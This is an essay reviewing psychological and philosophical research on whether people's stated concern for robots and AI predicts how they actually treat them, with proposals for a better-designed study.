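The written comments show a conflict that doesn't appear in either set of numbers. The software detected almost no anger in the people who watched the spider robot, but some of them wrote that they felt bad for it and thought they shouldn't. One wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it", and compared the scene to someone torturing a spider or crab for fun. Others wrote that the robot couldn't feel pain, so what happened was no big deal.

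## How well stated concern predicts treatment

Researchers can test whether stated concern predicts treatment only by measuring both in the same people. Many studies of robots and AI record what the same people say and do, but their questions are often about something other than whether the act is wrong.

| Case | What researchers asked | What people did | Same people? | Treatment compared with answers |
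|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off a pleading Nao | Attitudes to robots in general | Most switched it off | Yes | Can't tell |
| Shocking a Lego robot | Nothing | All gave the maximum shock | No answers | Can't tell |
| Shocking a virtual woman | Whether they had wanted to stop | Most gave every shock | Yes | Harsher for some |
| Agreeing to hit Pepper | Whether they had wanted to | Nearly all agreed | Yes | Harsher for most |
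| Sacrificing an imaginary robot | What they would do | Not observed | No acts | Can't tell |
| Harming an AI for five cents | Whether it could suffer | Refused about half the time | Yes | Gentler |
| Exploiting an AI in cooperation games | How guilty they felt | Shared less than with humans | Yes | Roughly matched |
| Insulting chatbots | Whether they were polite or abusive | Sent a small share of hostile messages | No | Can't tell |
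| Hitting a robot in a mall | Whether it felt stress or pain | Hit it | Yes | Harsher for about half |
| Watching an adult shut Robovie in a closet | Whether that was wrong | Mostly stayed silent | Yes | Less protective for many |
| Seeing a man mistreat Cozmo | Whether they had intervened, and why | Nearly all set it upright | Yes | Gentler for some |
| Watching abuse on video | How acceptable it was | Not observed | No acts | Can't tell |

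In eight of the 12 cases, the same people answered questions and acted, but they mostly answered afterwards. Only one of those eight studies asked every participant directly whether the act was wrong, and in that study an adult put the robot in a closet while the children watched. Bartneck and Keijsers also asked how acceptable the abuse was, but their participants only saw it on video.

The last column depends heavily on which of people's answers we compare with how they acted. People in the AI Harm Game were gentler than their beliefs about suffering would suggest. But *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that many of them also called harming the AI "just wrong", and those who said this and spared it acted in line with that view.

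The table also can't show whether the people who expressed the most concern were the gentlest. Researchers have published few correlations between individual people's characteristics and how they treated robots or AI, and most of those use predictors other than stated concern. In an MIT study, for example, people with more compassion for others in general hesitated more before striking a toy robot, at least when the robot was given a backstory.

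### The Moral Concern for Robots Scale

Tatsuya Nomura, who interviewed the children in the mall, introduced the Moral Concern for Robots Scale with Takayuki Kanda and Sachie Yamada in their 2019 paper, *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots*. The questionnaire is meant to measure how far people think a robot counts morally and should be looked after and kept from harm.

In an online survey of 200 people, scores on the scale predicted people's stated intentions to help others. The paper calls this predictive validity, a term that usually suggests that a test forecasts later behavior, but here both measures were people's own statements. People who say that robots deserve protection will probably also say they would help one, and anyone who wants to seem kind has a reason to give both answers.

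The HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024), an expert review of the scale, found that the paper met five of 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire. Nomura and colleagues had used a statistical method to sort the items into groups, and had reported on the scale's reliability and validity. But they had not defined moral concern or listed the final items, which makes it hard for anyone else to use the scale or judge what it measures. (The paper is only two pages long, so some of these omissions may be due to lack of space.)

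In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat (2023) review how moral consideration for one being can spread to another. They note that most studies involving AI have measured intentions rather than behavior. They also cite a meta-analysis of environmental research, in which doing one thing for the environment made people intend to do others but didn't necessarily lead them to do so. For example, someone who starts taking shorter showers might resolve to save electricity too, but not follow through.

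Researchers could fairly easily test the scale against behavior, for example by giving it to people a few weeks before the Cozmo experiment and seeing whether those with higher scores do more to protect the robot.

### Telling people that a robot has a mind

Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck tested whether people are less likely to mistreat a robot if they perceive it as having a mind. They distinguished explicit mind perception, a considered judgment that something can think or feel, from implicit mind perception, a quick, automatic reaction to cues such as a cry of distress. The two can differ; a 2019 study by Jaime Banks found no significant relation between how people interpreted a robot's behavior and whether they said it had a mind.

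In the first experiment, 193 people read online about someone mistreating a robot, for instance by insulting it, tampering with its power supply or switching it off against its wishes. Some read that the robot could think and feel, and others that it couldn't, even if it seemed to. Depending on the version, the robot ignored the mistreatment, objected without emotion or objected emotionally.

People condemned the mistreatment slightly more if they had read that the robot could think and feel (3.27 against 2.96 on a seven-point scale), and the description accounted for about 2% of the variation in their answers. The result for implicit mind perception was less clear, because people condemned the mistreatment more when the robot objected emotionally than when it didn't react (3.29 against 2.86), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An unemotional objection seemed to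 have much the same effect, so people may have disapproved of someone ignoring a clear request, whether or not the robot seemed upset.

These answers are still only what people say. In the second experiment, Keijsers and Bartneck had 67 people on a university campus spend ten minutes with Vector, a small robot that chirps and makes faces with its eyes. Half had read that Vector could think and feel, and the other half that it couldn't. Participants tried out a list of commands and actions that included calling Vector a bad robot and shaking it upside down.

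Participants then chose one of four reviews of Vector for the lab to display next to it at an open day. The reviews formed two pairs, each with two reviews that were about equally positive and informative, but one was more condescending. Keijsers and Bartneck treated choosing a more condescending review as a way of humiliating the robot. Finally, participants rated how acceptable it would be to repeat the unpleasant actions over a long period.

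Participants condemned mistreating Vector more if they had read that it had a mind (3.98 against 3.57 on a five-point scale), but those who had read this were no less likely to choose a condescending review. Across individuals, people who condemned mistreatment more were more likely to choose a condescending review. The odds of choosing one roughly tripled for each extra point of condemnation, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 75%.

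This is one of the few direct comparisons between how strongly people condemn mistreating a particular machine and how they themselves treat it, and those who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a demeaning review. The result deserves little weight. Keijsers and Bartneck hadn't planned the analysis, and the sample was so small that each additional point of condemnation could have multiplied the odds of choosing such a review by anywhere from about 1.5 to 8. They also question whether people who chose those reviews meant to humiliate Vector. Somebody who finds the robot adorable might object to shaking it and also like a review that talks down to it, as people talk down to puppies. The questions about mistreatment also came after the choice, so some participants may have condemned it more strongly to make up for a review they regretted.

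### Punishing a robot's mistakes

Keijsers and Bartneck found a more intuitive pattern in an earlier experiment with a virtual robot, *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018). Participants who attributed less mind to the robot responded to it more aggressively.

Keijsers led a larger experiment with 217 people to see whether this held for a robot in the room. Of these, 143 dealt with an animated Nao online and 74 with a real one in a laboratory. Nao guessed which emotion a face showed, and participants gave it feedback by setting its energy supply from 0 to 100. At lower settings, its lights dimmed and its speech slurred. The researchers measured punishment by how little energy participants gave Nao after wrong answers, then asked participants how far they thought Nao could think and feel.

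Some participants were "teachers" who decided which answers were right, and others were "assistants" who had to accept the answers given in their instructions. One version of the introductory video ended with 20 extra seconds about robots replacing workers and warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

Among assistants who hadn't seen the warning, those who attributed more mind to Nao punished it less. A rating one-tenth of the scale higher went with about 4 more points of energy. Among assistants who had seen the warning, the same difference went with about 3 fewer points. Teachers' ratings had little to do with how they punished the robot. In a single correlation for all 217 people, the opposite relationships would partly cancel out.

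The researchers suggest that people who have just seen a warning about robots taking over find a robot with more of a mind more dangerous. This is plausible, but people who saw the warning did not report feeling more threatened by robots. The analysis also included many combinations of factors, and several effects only just reached significance, so the reversal may not replicate.

The study has two other limitations as a test of whether concern predicts treatment. Participants rated Nao's mind, and someone can believe that a robot thinks without believing that it would be wrong to cut its power. They also gave their ratings after the punishment, which may have changed their answers. People sometimes play down the minds of those they hurt, which would make harsh punishers give lower ratings. But Ward and colleagues found that people attribute more capacity for pain to a robot when they read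 about someone harming it. Collecting the ratings before the punishment would avoid both effects.

Even without these problems, mind perception seems to be an unreliable predictor of how people treat machines. In the Cleverbot conversations that Keijsers and colleagues analyzed, people were more abusive when the chatbot seemed more human. In the 2018 experiment, however, participants were more aggressive when the robot seemed to have less of a mind.

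### Benchmarks from other subjects

Psychologists have studied how well attitudes predict behavior for much longer in other areas. Allan Wicker's 1969 review found that correlations were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. Two later reviews found stronger correlations. In 1995, Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies of attitudes and later behavior, and in 2002, Paschal Sheeran reviewed 422 studies of intentions and behavior, many of them about health. In 2008, Cara Talaska, Susan Fiske and Shelly Chaiken combined 57 studies of racial attitudes and discrimination.

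| What the studies compared | Average correlation | Variance explained | People above average on the first measure who are also above average on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial attitudes and discrimination | 0.26 | 7% | 58 in 100 |
| Attitudes and later behavior | 0.38 | 14% | 62 in 100 |
| Intentions and behavior | 0.53 | 28% | 68 in 100 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. At 0.38, attitudes account for 14% of the variation in people's behavior. The rest comes from other factors and from errors in measuring both attitudes and behavior. The last column expresses the correlation as a number of people, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. If concern for machines predicted treatment at 0.38, 62 of every 100 people with above-average concern would treat a machine more gently than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

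Stated concern for machines probably predicts treatment less well than attitudes usually predict behavior. In a 2006 meta-analysis, Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín found that attitudes predict behavior better when they are stable, come to mind easily and are based on direct experience. Few people have had much reason to consider whether a robot can be wronged, so many may be making up their minds as they answer. Most surveys also ask about AI in general rather than one act toward one machine. In the few studies Kraus found that compared the two kinds of attitude, general attitudes had an average correlation of 0.13 with behavior, while attitudes toward the specific behavior averaged 0.54.

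Research on discrimination may be the closest parallel, because it also compares people's views of a group with how they treat its members. Talaska and colleagues found that people's emotions toward a racial group predicted discrimination about twice as well as their beliefs about it. Beliefs were related to self-reported discrimination but not to the discrimination researchers observed. If people react to machines similarly, asking how they would feel about hurting a robot may be a better predictor of how they treat it than asking whether it can suffer.

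The average for intentions may be too high, since many of the studies relied on people to report their own behavior. Sheeran also found that about half of those who intended to do something didn't do it, while hardly anyone acted without intending to. This pattern may not hold for robots, because exercising takes effort, whereas sparing a robot often means doing nothing, at least when nobody is telling you to hit it.

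People's statements about what they will do next can be quite reliable. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, where most participants played an AI, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate. When their partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. But cooperating was usually in the participants' interest, so their kept promises aren't much evidence about moral concern.

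Interventions also tend to change what people do less than what they say. Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 47 experiments found that shifting intentions by 0.66 standard deviations shifted behavior by 0.36, a little over half as much. In the Vector experiment, telling people the robot had a mind raised their condemnation of mistreatment by about 0.5 standard deviations. If treatment changed by half as much, a study with 67 people would fail to detect the effect about four times in five. The failure to find fewer condescending reviews is therefore weak evidence that the description did not affect treatment.

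Qin and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies, which Anwar and Georgalos summarize, is the largest comparison of attitudes and behavior toward AI. It found that people favored an AI over a human only when they thought the AI was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. This preference was weaker in studies that measured behavior than in those that measured attitudes.

People's attitudes to AI seem warmer than their behavior. But appreciating an AI's abilities is different from caring whether it suffers, and someone might gladly take an AI's advice and then insult it. The meta-analysis also compares averages from different studies rather than what the same people say and do.

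### A decisive test

A decisive study would ask people whether a particular act toward a particular machine is wrong, then give the same people a chance to do it. The question should come at least a couple of weeks before that chance, mixed in with questions on other subjects, so that people don't act just to look consistent with their answers. People should have to give something up to spare the machine, and nobody should instruct or urge them to harm it.

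The AI Harm Game already gives players a free choice with a real cost. However, it asks about the AI's capacity to suffer, which most participants rate at or near zero, so the answers vary too little to predict much. Researchers could instead ask players, two weeks before the game, how wrong it would be to accept five cents for making this chatbot beg for mercy. They should also leave some players out of the survey, to check whether answering it changes how people play.

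A study would need only a few hundred people to have a good chance of detecting a weak correlation between stated concern and treatment. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, so that concern explains 4% of the variation in treatment. Researchers would need about 194 people for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, and about 259 for a 90% chance. A study with 67 people, like the one with Vector, would have only about a 37% chance.

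Those figures assume that treatment varies by degrees, such as the number of rounds in which someone harms the AI over a long game. A single yes-or-no choice provides less information, so the study needs about 300 people if half of them spare the AI, and about 570 if only one in ten does. A pilot is therefore worth running to find a bonus that tempts about half of participants to harm the AI. Some people will also not return after two weeks, and if a fifth drop out, researchers would have to start with about 380 to end up with 300.

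Detecting a correlation takes fewer participants than measuring it precisely. If a study of 194 people finds a correlation of 0.2, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.06, which would be almost useless for prediction, to 0.33, which is close to Kraus's average. Estimating it to within about 0.05 would take around 1,400 people. That would be impractical with a Nao robot in a laboratory but should be affordable with a chatbot and five-cent bonuses.

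## Why words and conduct differ, and which shows what people care about

A good experiment could measure the gap between what people say about a machine and how they treat it, but wouldn't explain it. People may react to a machine's distress before they have thought about it. Harming or helping a machine may change what they think it can feel, or they may play down its feelings to excuse how they treated it. They may also just want to look good. The explanation affects whether people's words or their conduct are the better guide to what they care about.

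### Automatic reactions and considered answers

People may feel sympathy at a cry of pain before they think about what is crying, but a survey question gives them time to remember that a robot is a machine. If they act on the quick reaction but answer surveys after reflection, they will often treat machines more gently than their stated beliefs suggest. *Reluctance to Harm AI* gives roughly this explanation for the AI Harm Game: on reflection, people reject the idea that current AIs have experiences, but they may still feel a moral aversion to harming one that responds to them.

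This explanation predicts that people in a hurry will be more inclined to see a victim. In a 2014 study by Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward, people saw more victims in offensive but seemingly harmless acts when they had to answer quickly. The acts didn't involve robots, however.

Evidence from brain scans is harder to interpret. In another 2014 study, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of someone mistreating a human, a robot and a cardboard box. People reported as much empathy for the robot as for the human, but an area of the brain linked to emotional distress was more active when they watched the human. If the scans reflect automatic sympathy, people reported more sympathy for the robot than they felt, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

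The AI Harm Game itself also fits the explanation poorly. If people had spared the AI on impulse and then thought better of it, they should have harmed it more in later rounds, but they harmed it less. The control group is a bigger problem, because players who knew that the pleas were pre-written were apparently quite willing to press "Harm". An automatic reaction to pleading should have held them back too. Many of the players who spared the live AI also said that harming it was wrong, so on reflection they stood by what they had done. (They may have thought of the reason afterwards, of course.)

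*The Moral Status of AI and the Precautionary Principle* (Kaczmarek, 2026) describes a theory by the philosopher Paula Sweeney that would remove the contradiction. She thinks of a social robot as both a machine and a fictional character that the machine embodies. We can pity the character while knowing that the machine feels nothing, much as we cry at films without believing in the people on screen. This may well describe some people's tenderness toward robots, but pre-written pleas are fiction too, and they didn't stop the control group. People seem to need some sense that a live system is responding to them.

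### How harming or helping changes the mind people see

People's beliefs about a machine's mind can affect how they treat it, but seeing how it is treated can also affect those beliefs. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found that people who read about someone intentionally harming a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state credited the victim with more of a mind than people who read a version without the harm.

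The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes one story in which a nurse deliberately unplugged a patient's food supply and another in which a scientist stabbed a social robot called George with a scalpel. Readers credited the victims with hunger, self-control and planning, as well as the ability to suffer.

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed the theory behind this result. They argue that people understand every moral wrong as one being intentionally making another suffer. If people see an apparent wrong without an obvious victim, they infer one, a process psychologists call dyadic completion. As Ward explained it, they conclude that "someone must be there to receive that wrong."

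Ward and colleagues found the reverse when the victim was Sharon, an ordinary woman whose boss physically abused her. People who read about the abuse credited her with less mind, and less ability to feel pain, than people who read that her boss had behaved normally. The researchers suggest that abuse makes people dehumanize a victim who clearly has a mind, but see a mind in one who seems to lack it.

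Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated the George experiment twice, with 429 and 677 people. They also varied whether George could detect and show emotions. Some participants read that a Dr. Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits, and others read that he regularly stabbed its sensors. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

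| Experiment and robot | Pain rating if Richardson stabbed George | Pain rating if he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, George doesn't | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, George doesn't | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The harm-made mind effect appeared both times, but it was small. The stabbing raised the pain rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while the ability to show emotions raised it by about 0.8 to 1.2. Every average was well below the midpoint of 4. The stabbing made people slightly less sure that George couldn't feel pain, but it didn't convince most of them that George could.

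Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people also dehumanize a robot when someone harms it, but the evidence for this is weaker. Overall, readers credited George with about as much mind whether or not Richardson stabbed it. The researchers' statistical model explains the similar ratings as two opposing effects that roughly cancel out. In the first experiment, the stabbing led readers to rate George's pain higher, which raised its perceived mind by an estimated 0.13 points. Among readers who gave the same pain rating, the stabbing lowered George's perceived mind by 0.18 points.

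That negative effect could appear even if the stabbing led nobody to credit George with less mind. Suppose the stabbing raises everyone's pain rating by one point and changes nothing else. If two readers both rate George's pain at 3 and only one read about the stabbing, that one would have answered 2 without it. People who answer 2 generally credit a robot with less mind than people who answer 3, so the model would show the stabbing lowering George's perceived mind. The same doubt applies to *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (2022), which reports that seeing a robot in a harmful situation made people like it more because they felt empathy, but also had a negative effect that did not come through empathy.

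It is also unclear whether readers are completing a moral pair or just responding to an injury. Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, showed 253 people a picture of a robotic or human face. Someone was either pointing a taser at it or offering it a flower, and in half the pictures the face had a burn. People attributed more mind to the burned faces, but the taser and the flower made no difference. If people imagine a mind because they see somebody acting badly, the taser should have had some effect. (Nobody had fired it yet, so some viewers may not have seen a completed wrong.)

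Helping a robot can also change how people see it. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. People who imagined repairing it themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined just moving it to the next room. They were also more reluctant to throw it away, but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Imagining the relative repairing it made no reliable difference, so the result can't be explained simply by a working robot seeming more alive than a broken one. However, people may want to keep something they have put work into, whatever they think it feels.

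These experiments are a reason to distrust answers people give after they have acted. Half of the children who had abused the robot in the Japanese mall later said they had caused it stress or pain, but some may have come to think so because they had hit it. The effect can't be very large everywhere, though. In the AI Harm Game, people's ratings of the AI's capacity to suffer hardly rose, even though they had read its pleas and many had caused them.

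### Playing down a victim's feelings

People who benefit from harm have a reason to see less mind in the victim. The best evidence comes from research on the meat paradox. Most people care about animals and hate cruelty to them, but they also pay for animals to suffer by buying meat. They could resolve the conflict by giving up meat, but it is easier to see less mind in the animals.

In 2010, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian had people eat either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef thought that fewer animals deserved moral concern. The researchers chose at random who ate what, so the beef eaters hadn't simply started out caring less. Bastian and colleagues reported in 2012 that just expecting to eat meat shortly afterwards led people to attribute less mental capacity to the animals it came from.

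If people treat machines the same way, those who gain from harming a machine should think less of its mind afterwards, while those who only watch should think more of it. This would reconcile the meat paradox with the harm-made mind. Ward's readers hadn't stabbed George or benefited from the stabbing, so they had no harm to excuse. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for this in their study of imaginary robots, where people expressed less concern for robots that did hazardous work for humans.

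The AI Harm Game could provide a better test. Its designers asked players to rate the AI's capacity to suffer before and after the game, but have reported only averages across all players. If players who took the money lowered their ratings and players who refused it raised theirs, the average could barely change. Comparing the two groups would show whether this happened, though most players rated the AI so close to zero that they had little room to go lower.

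For the same reason, the meat paradox probably doesn't explain much of how people treat today's machines. A meat eater has to justify eating an animal that most people believe can suffer. Someone who takes advantage of an AI in the Trust game can just say it's a computer, and most people would accept that excuse. The excuse would matter more if people came to believe AIs could suffer but still wanted to use them.

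The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think people are more inclined to deny that nonhumans have minds than to imagine that they do, partly because denial lets people exploit nonhumans. Kaczmarek replies that people already do both with machines, and that the risk of overlooking a mind also depends on what the machine is like. Kaczmarek is right, because a motive for denying that a machine has feelings doesn't show that it has them. But the motive is a good reason to be suspicious when people who profit from a machine say confidently that it feels nothing.

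### Looking good and not looking foolish

People often give the answer that makes them look good, which psychologists call social desirability. With machines, this can push words and conduct in opposite directions. Someone might treat a robot gently because hitting it could look cruel, but insist that it is only a machine because admitting they feel sorry for it could look silly.

Both worries are realistic. Wieringa and colleagues also asked readers to rate how much Dr. Richardson seemed like someone who helps and feels for others. Readers rated him much lower if he stabbed George, and the stabbing accounted for about 36% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 22% in the second. In the first story, he did it because he envied the robot's creator, so readers may have disliked him for spiting a colleague. But in the second story, he had created the robot himself and stabbed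 it because he was bored with its upkeep, and readers still thought much less of him. By contrast, one bystander in the Cozmo experiment was afraid of being judged for caring about a robot.

Which behavior looks good depends on who is watching. Children in the mall may have impressed their friends by hitting the robot. Refusing to hit Pepper in Glasgow could have seemed rude to the experimenter.

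If reputation explains the gap between words and conduct, the gap should shrink when people answer and act in private. The players of the AI Harm Game played online and never met the researchers, but they still gave up money to spare an AI they said felt nothing. Concern for what others think can't easily explain that, unless players were thinking of the researchers who would read their answers. People also still want to think well of themselves in private, and some players said they didn't want to be the type of person who would harm the AI.

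Psychologists can get less flattering answers by connecting people to a fake lie detector. Neal Roese and David Jamieson's 1993 review found that people are more willing to admit embarrassing things when they think the machine would expose a lie. Researchers could use this method when asking people whether they feel sorry for a robot they have just been told to hit. If more people said yes than in an ordinary interview, that would mean some people hide their concern out of embarrassment, while fewer saying yes would mean some people pretend to be concerned.

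### What a costly choice reveals

Economists often prefer to infer what people want from what they choose, an approach that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938 and that they now call revealed preference. By this reasoning, how people treat machines shows their real priorities when they have something to lose. Someone who says in a survey that AIs deserve respect but makes one beg in order to earn five cents evidently cares more about the money than about respecting the AI. If people say that an AI feels nothing but pay to spare it, they care about it more than they admit.

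There are good reasons to accept this argument. People can say kind things without giving anything up, and they can be far too optimistic about how they would behave. In FeldmanHall's experiment, some people only imagined the choice and predicted how much money they would keep. People who really faced it kept about eight times that amount.

But choices can mislead too. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for money, health and long life. People say that relationships matter more to them than income, then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. They may also think life is priceless but forget to wear a seatbelt, which shows inattention more than a low opinion of life. The paper concludes that methods based on people's choices are "not automatically superior" to asking them.

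One of their examples is how economists estimate the value people place on their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. This works only if workers can weigh a small change in their risk of death, and people are bad at that. Players of the AI Harm Game similarly have to weigh five cents against a small, unknown chance that a chatbot suffers. Even someone who cared a great deal about suffering might misjudge that trade-off.

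A player who gives up 15 cents by pressing "Not Harm" three times shows that something mattered to them at least that much, but not whether it was the AI's welfare, their self-respect or not having to read the pleas. If the same player would harm the AI for $5, that sets a rough upper limit on how much they will give up, but it doesn't show that they were indifferent all along. People who buy a coffee instead of giving the money to famine relief may still care about famine. Choices that require giving something up are therefore good evidence of how people rank two things in a particular situation, but much weaker evidence of why they rank them that way, or of whether they care at all about the one they ranked lower.

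### The case for considered judgment

Critics of the revealed-priority argument can point out that conduct toward machines reflects habit, discomfort, self-image and respect for property as well as moral concern. They think people's considered judgments are a better guide to what they care about. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls used "considered judgments" to mean moral judgments that people make confidently, when they aren't upset or frightened and don't stand to gain from the answer.

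The mallet experiment in Glasgow supports the view that words can show what people care about better than conduct does. Almost all the participants agreed to hit the robot, Pepper, whether they wanted to or not, so only the interviews could separate the reluctant from the willing. The interviews also showed that many participants had been thinking about the robot's price. They gave these interviews just after a stressful trick, so their answers weren't as calm as Rawls would want, but the answers were still more informative than the participants' agreement to hit Pepper.

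Most survey answers don't meet Rawls's standard, however. People who have never thought about whether a chatbot can be wronged are not giving a considered judgment when they take a few seconds to set a slider between 0 and 100. The meat paradox also suggests that calm, sincere judgments can be biased. Someone who has just eaten beef may say that cows have little moral importance partly because of the meal. Someone whose job depends on overworking robots might be biased in the same way.

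People also think about usefulness when they describe good treatment. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, showed 442 Americans a video of a robot called Ray introducing itself, then asked them to imagine people treating it morally or immorally. They easily imagined both, from affirming that Ray was a person to damaging its body, but Banks found that even the good treatment was partly utilitarian. People's answers can therefore reflect mixed motives, just as their behavior can, though follow-up questions can help separate them.

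Researchers could learn more by showing people the conflict between their words and conduct and letting them respond. Suppose a player rates an AI's capacity to suffer at zero but still gives up 15 cents to spare it from harm. A researcher could point this out and offer to pay the player 15 cents to have the AI harmed after all. A player who takes the money probably acted on a passing feeling the first time. One who refuses has thought about the conflict and still accepts the cost, which is better evidence of what that person cares about than either the rating or the first choice. The researcher would have to make the offer neutrally, since some people will stick to a choice just to seem consistent.

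### Cruelty and character

On another view, how people treat machines matters even if the machines feel nothing, because cruelty reflects a person's character or makes it worse. Kaczmarek, who thinks people shouldn't grant moral status to current AI, defends this view. Kaczmarek asks what we should think of someone who buys a humanlike robot to abuse it, or who takes out their anger on something that looks able to suffer when they could have used a punching bag.

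There is some evidence that cruelty to machines can reveal a bad character, which is a different claim from saying that it causes one. *Moral Concern for AI* found that people who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the AI. These are only averages, and many nice people must have pressed "Harm" for the money or out of curiosity. The readers who thought less of Dr. Richardson for stabbing George were also judging character by how someone treats a robot, but their reaction doesn't show that such judgments are accurate.

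There is much less evidence that cruelty to machines makes people crueler to each other. Kant made the claim about animals, writing that a person who is cruel to them is "no less hardened towards men". Wieringa and colleagues describe the evidence for a similar link with robots as scarce. Kaczmarek takes the worry about desensitization seriously but acknowledges, when discussing sexual fantasies about violence, that cause and effect are extremely difficult to prove and that the studies conflict.

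Violent video games may be the nearest well-studied comparison, and researchers disagree about those too. In 2018, Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull combined 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants and found that playing violent games predicted a small later increase in physical aggression. A year later, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between violent games and aggression in about 1,000 British teenagers. If there is a similar effect for robots, it is probably small, and a person who swears at a chatbot won't necessarily go on to abuse people.

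A defender of the character argument can accept all this, because virtue ethics judges conduct by the character it expresses and so treats enjoying cruelty as a fault even if it has no further effects. Weak evidence of spillover therefore counts against the prediction that robot abuse will lead to people being harmed, but not against the claim that it is bad to be someone who enjoys such abuse. Experiments can't settle that claim, because it is about which traits are good.

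The character argument depends on motive, which is often unknown. Kaczmarek's example is hitchBOT, a small Canadian robot that hitchhiked safely through several countries before someone decapitated it and left it by an American roadside in 2015. The argument applies if the vandals attacked the robot because it looked friendly and helpless. If they wanted its parts, they were thieves, as much at fault as if they had stripped a bicycle. Kaczmarek also sees the attack as a betrayal of the trust between strangers that hitchhiking depends on. That makes it worse than ordinary vandalism whatever the motive, but the people it wronged were those who had trusted strangers with the robot.

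People who spare a machine for the sake of their own character care about that, not the machine. Kaczmarek notes that other considerations could easily outweigh such reasons. These reasons apply only to needless cruelty, so almost any decent purpose should be enough to overcome them, which may help us recognize them. One participant in Glasgow seems to have reasoned this way, agreeing to hit Pepper for research but saying they would refuse to hit a robot at home because there would be no reason to. Someone who cared about Pepper for its own sake would also have asked whether the research was important enough to justify hurting it.
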